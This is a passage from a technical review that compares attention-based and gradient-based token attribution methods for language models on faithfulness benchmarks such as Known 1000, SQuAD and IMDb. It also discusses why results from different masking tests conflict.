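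Jantsch and colleagues also compared ways to score input tokens. Three of these, last-layer attention, mean attention and attention rollout, use only attention weights. Last-layer attention uses the weights that the last token assigns to the other tokens in the final layer, and mean attention averages the last token's weights over the layers. Their proposed method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), passes the output vector for the correct next token backward through a simplified version of the network. It then scores each input token by the inner product of the result and the token's embedding.

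They tested each ranking by replacing token embeddings with zeros and recording the probability of the correct next token. Disruption is the probability that remains after zeroing the top $K$ tokens, so a good ranking gives a low value. Recovery is the probability after zeroing everything except the top $K$, so a good ranking gives a high value. These correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The overall score is the difference between the areas under the two curves as $K$ grows:

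$$\text{total} = \text{AUC}_{\text{recovery}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{disruption}}.$$

The table gives the totals for three datasets. Known 1000 contains factual sentences to complete, such as one about the sport LeBron James plays. SQuAD contains questions about a supplied paragraph, and IMDb contains movie reviews. For SQuAD and IMDb, the researchers masked only tokens in the paragraph or the review.

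| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Mean attention beat all three gradient methods on every dataset, though its lead over Integrated Gradients on IMDb was tiny and the results come from a single run. By disruption alone, attention also beat LTP on two datasets. Last-layer attention lowered the probability most on Known 1000, and mean attention did so on SQuAD. The plain gradient was no better than random on either IMDb or SQuAD. All the other methods scored much lower on IMDb than on SQuAD. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this to sentiment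 being spread over many words, whereas a question often depends on one short passage.

The researchers also tested chat versions of Llama 2, Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, though not every model on every dataset. Across the eleven combinations of model and dataset, mean attention beat the plain gradient and gradient times input every time and Integrated Gradients ten times. The exception was Mistral on Known 1000, where Integrated Gradients scored 28.42 and mean attention 23.66. With Llama 2 on IMDb, mean attention beat LTP itself, 31.85 to 26.32.

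Rollout did much worse than the simpler attention scores. On Known 1000, it scored below random on all five of these models. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's warning that rollout is biased toward the first tokens in text generators. Studies that use rollout as their only measure of attention may therefore underrate attention.

### Reversals between studies

The advantage of attention disappears under a different masking test. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) also used Known 1000, plus two other tasks, to test six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It used soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which blank out part of each token's vector in proportion to the token's score instead of removing whole tokens. The paper reports each result as the logarithm of its ratio to a random baseline, so random scores get 0 and negative values are worse than random.

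| Method | Zeroed tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Soft masking, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 0 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | −0.01 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | −0.26 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 0.38 |

Both columns show results on Known 1000 for closely related models, but their scales differ, so only the ranking of the methods can be compared. Last-layer attention is the best of the four methods when the test zeroes whole tokens, but it is no better than random under soft masking. In the soft-masking test on this model, occlusion scored 0.78 and LIME scored 0.66. Averaged over the six models, one of the two attention methods came last on each of the three tasks.

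The size of the scores may explain the reversal. A soft test uses the scores themselves, while zeroing the top $K$ tokens uses only their order. In an example from *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), last-layer attention for the prompt "The capital of France is" gave 0.28 to the marker that opens the text and 0.14 or 0.15 to each of the five words. If attention weights are usually this even, soft masking blanks out about the same share of every word, and we would expect a near-random result. Attention can still score well on a test that uses only the order, because a tiny difference between two words is enough to rank them correctly.

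The two tests are therefore relevant to different uses of attribution scores. A reader who wants to know which few tokens to look at needs only the order of the scores to be right, but one who reads the shading of a heatmap as shares of responsibility needs their sizes to be right. The soft test suggests that the sizes of attention weights are not.

In soft tests, a method whose scores blank out more of the text may change the prediction more for that reason alone. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes adjusting the scores so that every method retains the same expected amount of information. Without such a correction, the poor results for attention in *Noiser* could partly reflect how much text each method blanked out.

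Even tests that use only the order in which a method ranks tokens can conflict. Hong and colleagues' method, DePass, splits each internal vector into one part per input token and follows the parts through the network. They compared it with the same three attention scores and with gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP. On Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest changed the probability of the correct answer most. When they kept only the top tokens, all the methods performed similarly, with the attention methods slightly ahead.

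Hong and colleagues also reported that DePass did best on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Testing the same model on Known 1000, Jantsch and colleagues found that plain last-layer attention beat DePass on both measures, scoring 6.53 against 7.55 on disruption and 28.85 against 26.29 on recovery. One difference between the tests is that Hong and colleagues joined the remaining tokens into a shorter prompt, while Jantsch and colleagues kept every position and put zeros in it.

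*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) tests attributions by preventing the model from attending to the chosen tokens while leaving the text intact. This could favor attention scores, because blocking a token that already receives almost no attention will usually change little. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods only under identical perturbations. The published figures come from different perturbations, so by that standard they can't be combined into one ranking.

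The ranking of the gradient methods also varies. Integrated Gradients beat gradient times input in all eleven of Jantsch and colleagues' comparisons, but gradient times input had the higher average on all three of Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' tasks. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, found both orders. They zeroed the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct token, so a more negative score is better. When Llama-3.2 3B had to predict the last word of a passage, gradient times input scored −1.12 and Integrated Gradients −0.69. On translation with Gemma-3 4B, Integrated Gradients scored −1.34 and gradient times input −1.17. Their comparison did not include attention.

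Some methods with "attention" in their names do not treat attention weights as scores. AttnLRP, for example, passes the model's output backward through every layer using rules designed for transformers. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 language model errors, counting how many top-ranked tokens they had to mask before the model stopped preferring the wrong token. The average was 1.7 tokens for AttnLRP and 3.7 for the plain gradient. This result supports AttnLRP, but it is not evidence for or against using attention weights as scores.

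### Studies that test their own methods

The researchers who proposed the new methods LTP, DePass, Noiser and Jacobian Scopes each chose their own tests and reported that their method did best in most or all of them. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), the proposed method also comes first on all five perturbation measures, and in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), it comes first in all 40 faithfulness tests in one set of comparisons. These methods cannot all be the best, so their winning margins are weak evidence.

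The researchers have less of a stake in whether attention or an older gradient method comes second, so that part of their results is less suspect. But they also have little reason to find the best configuration for a method they hope to beat. This could matter a lot for the plain gradient, which was close to random in Jantsch and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1. By contrast, Semantic Scope, one of the methods in *Jacobian Scopes*, did far better than random in all twelve of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, scoring −1.30 against −0.26 for random on Llama-3.2 1B, for example. It is the L2 norm of the gradient of the correct token's score, the version that found nearly every planted token on BERT. The models and texts differ, so configuration may not be the whole reason for the gap, but beating a weak version of the gradient would be little evidence that attention beats the best one.
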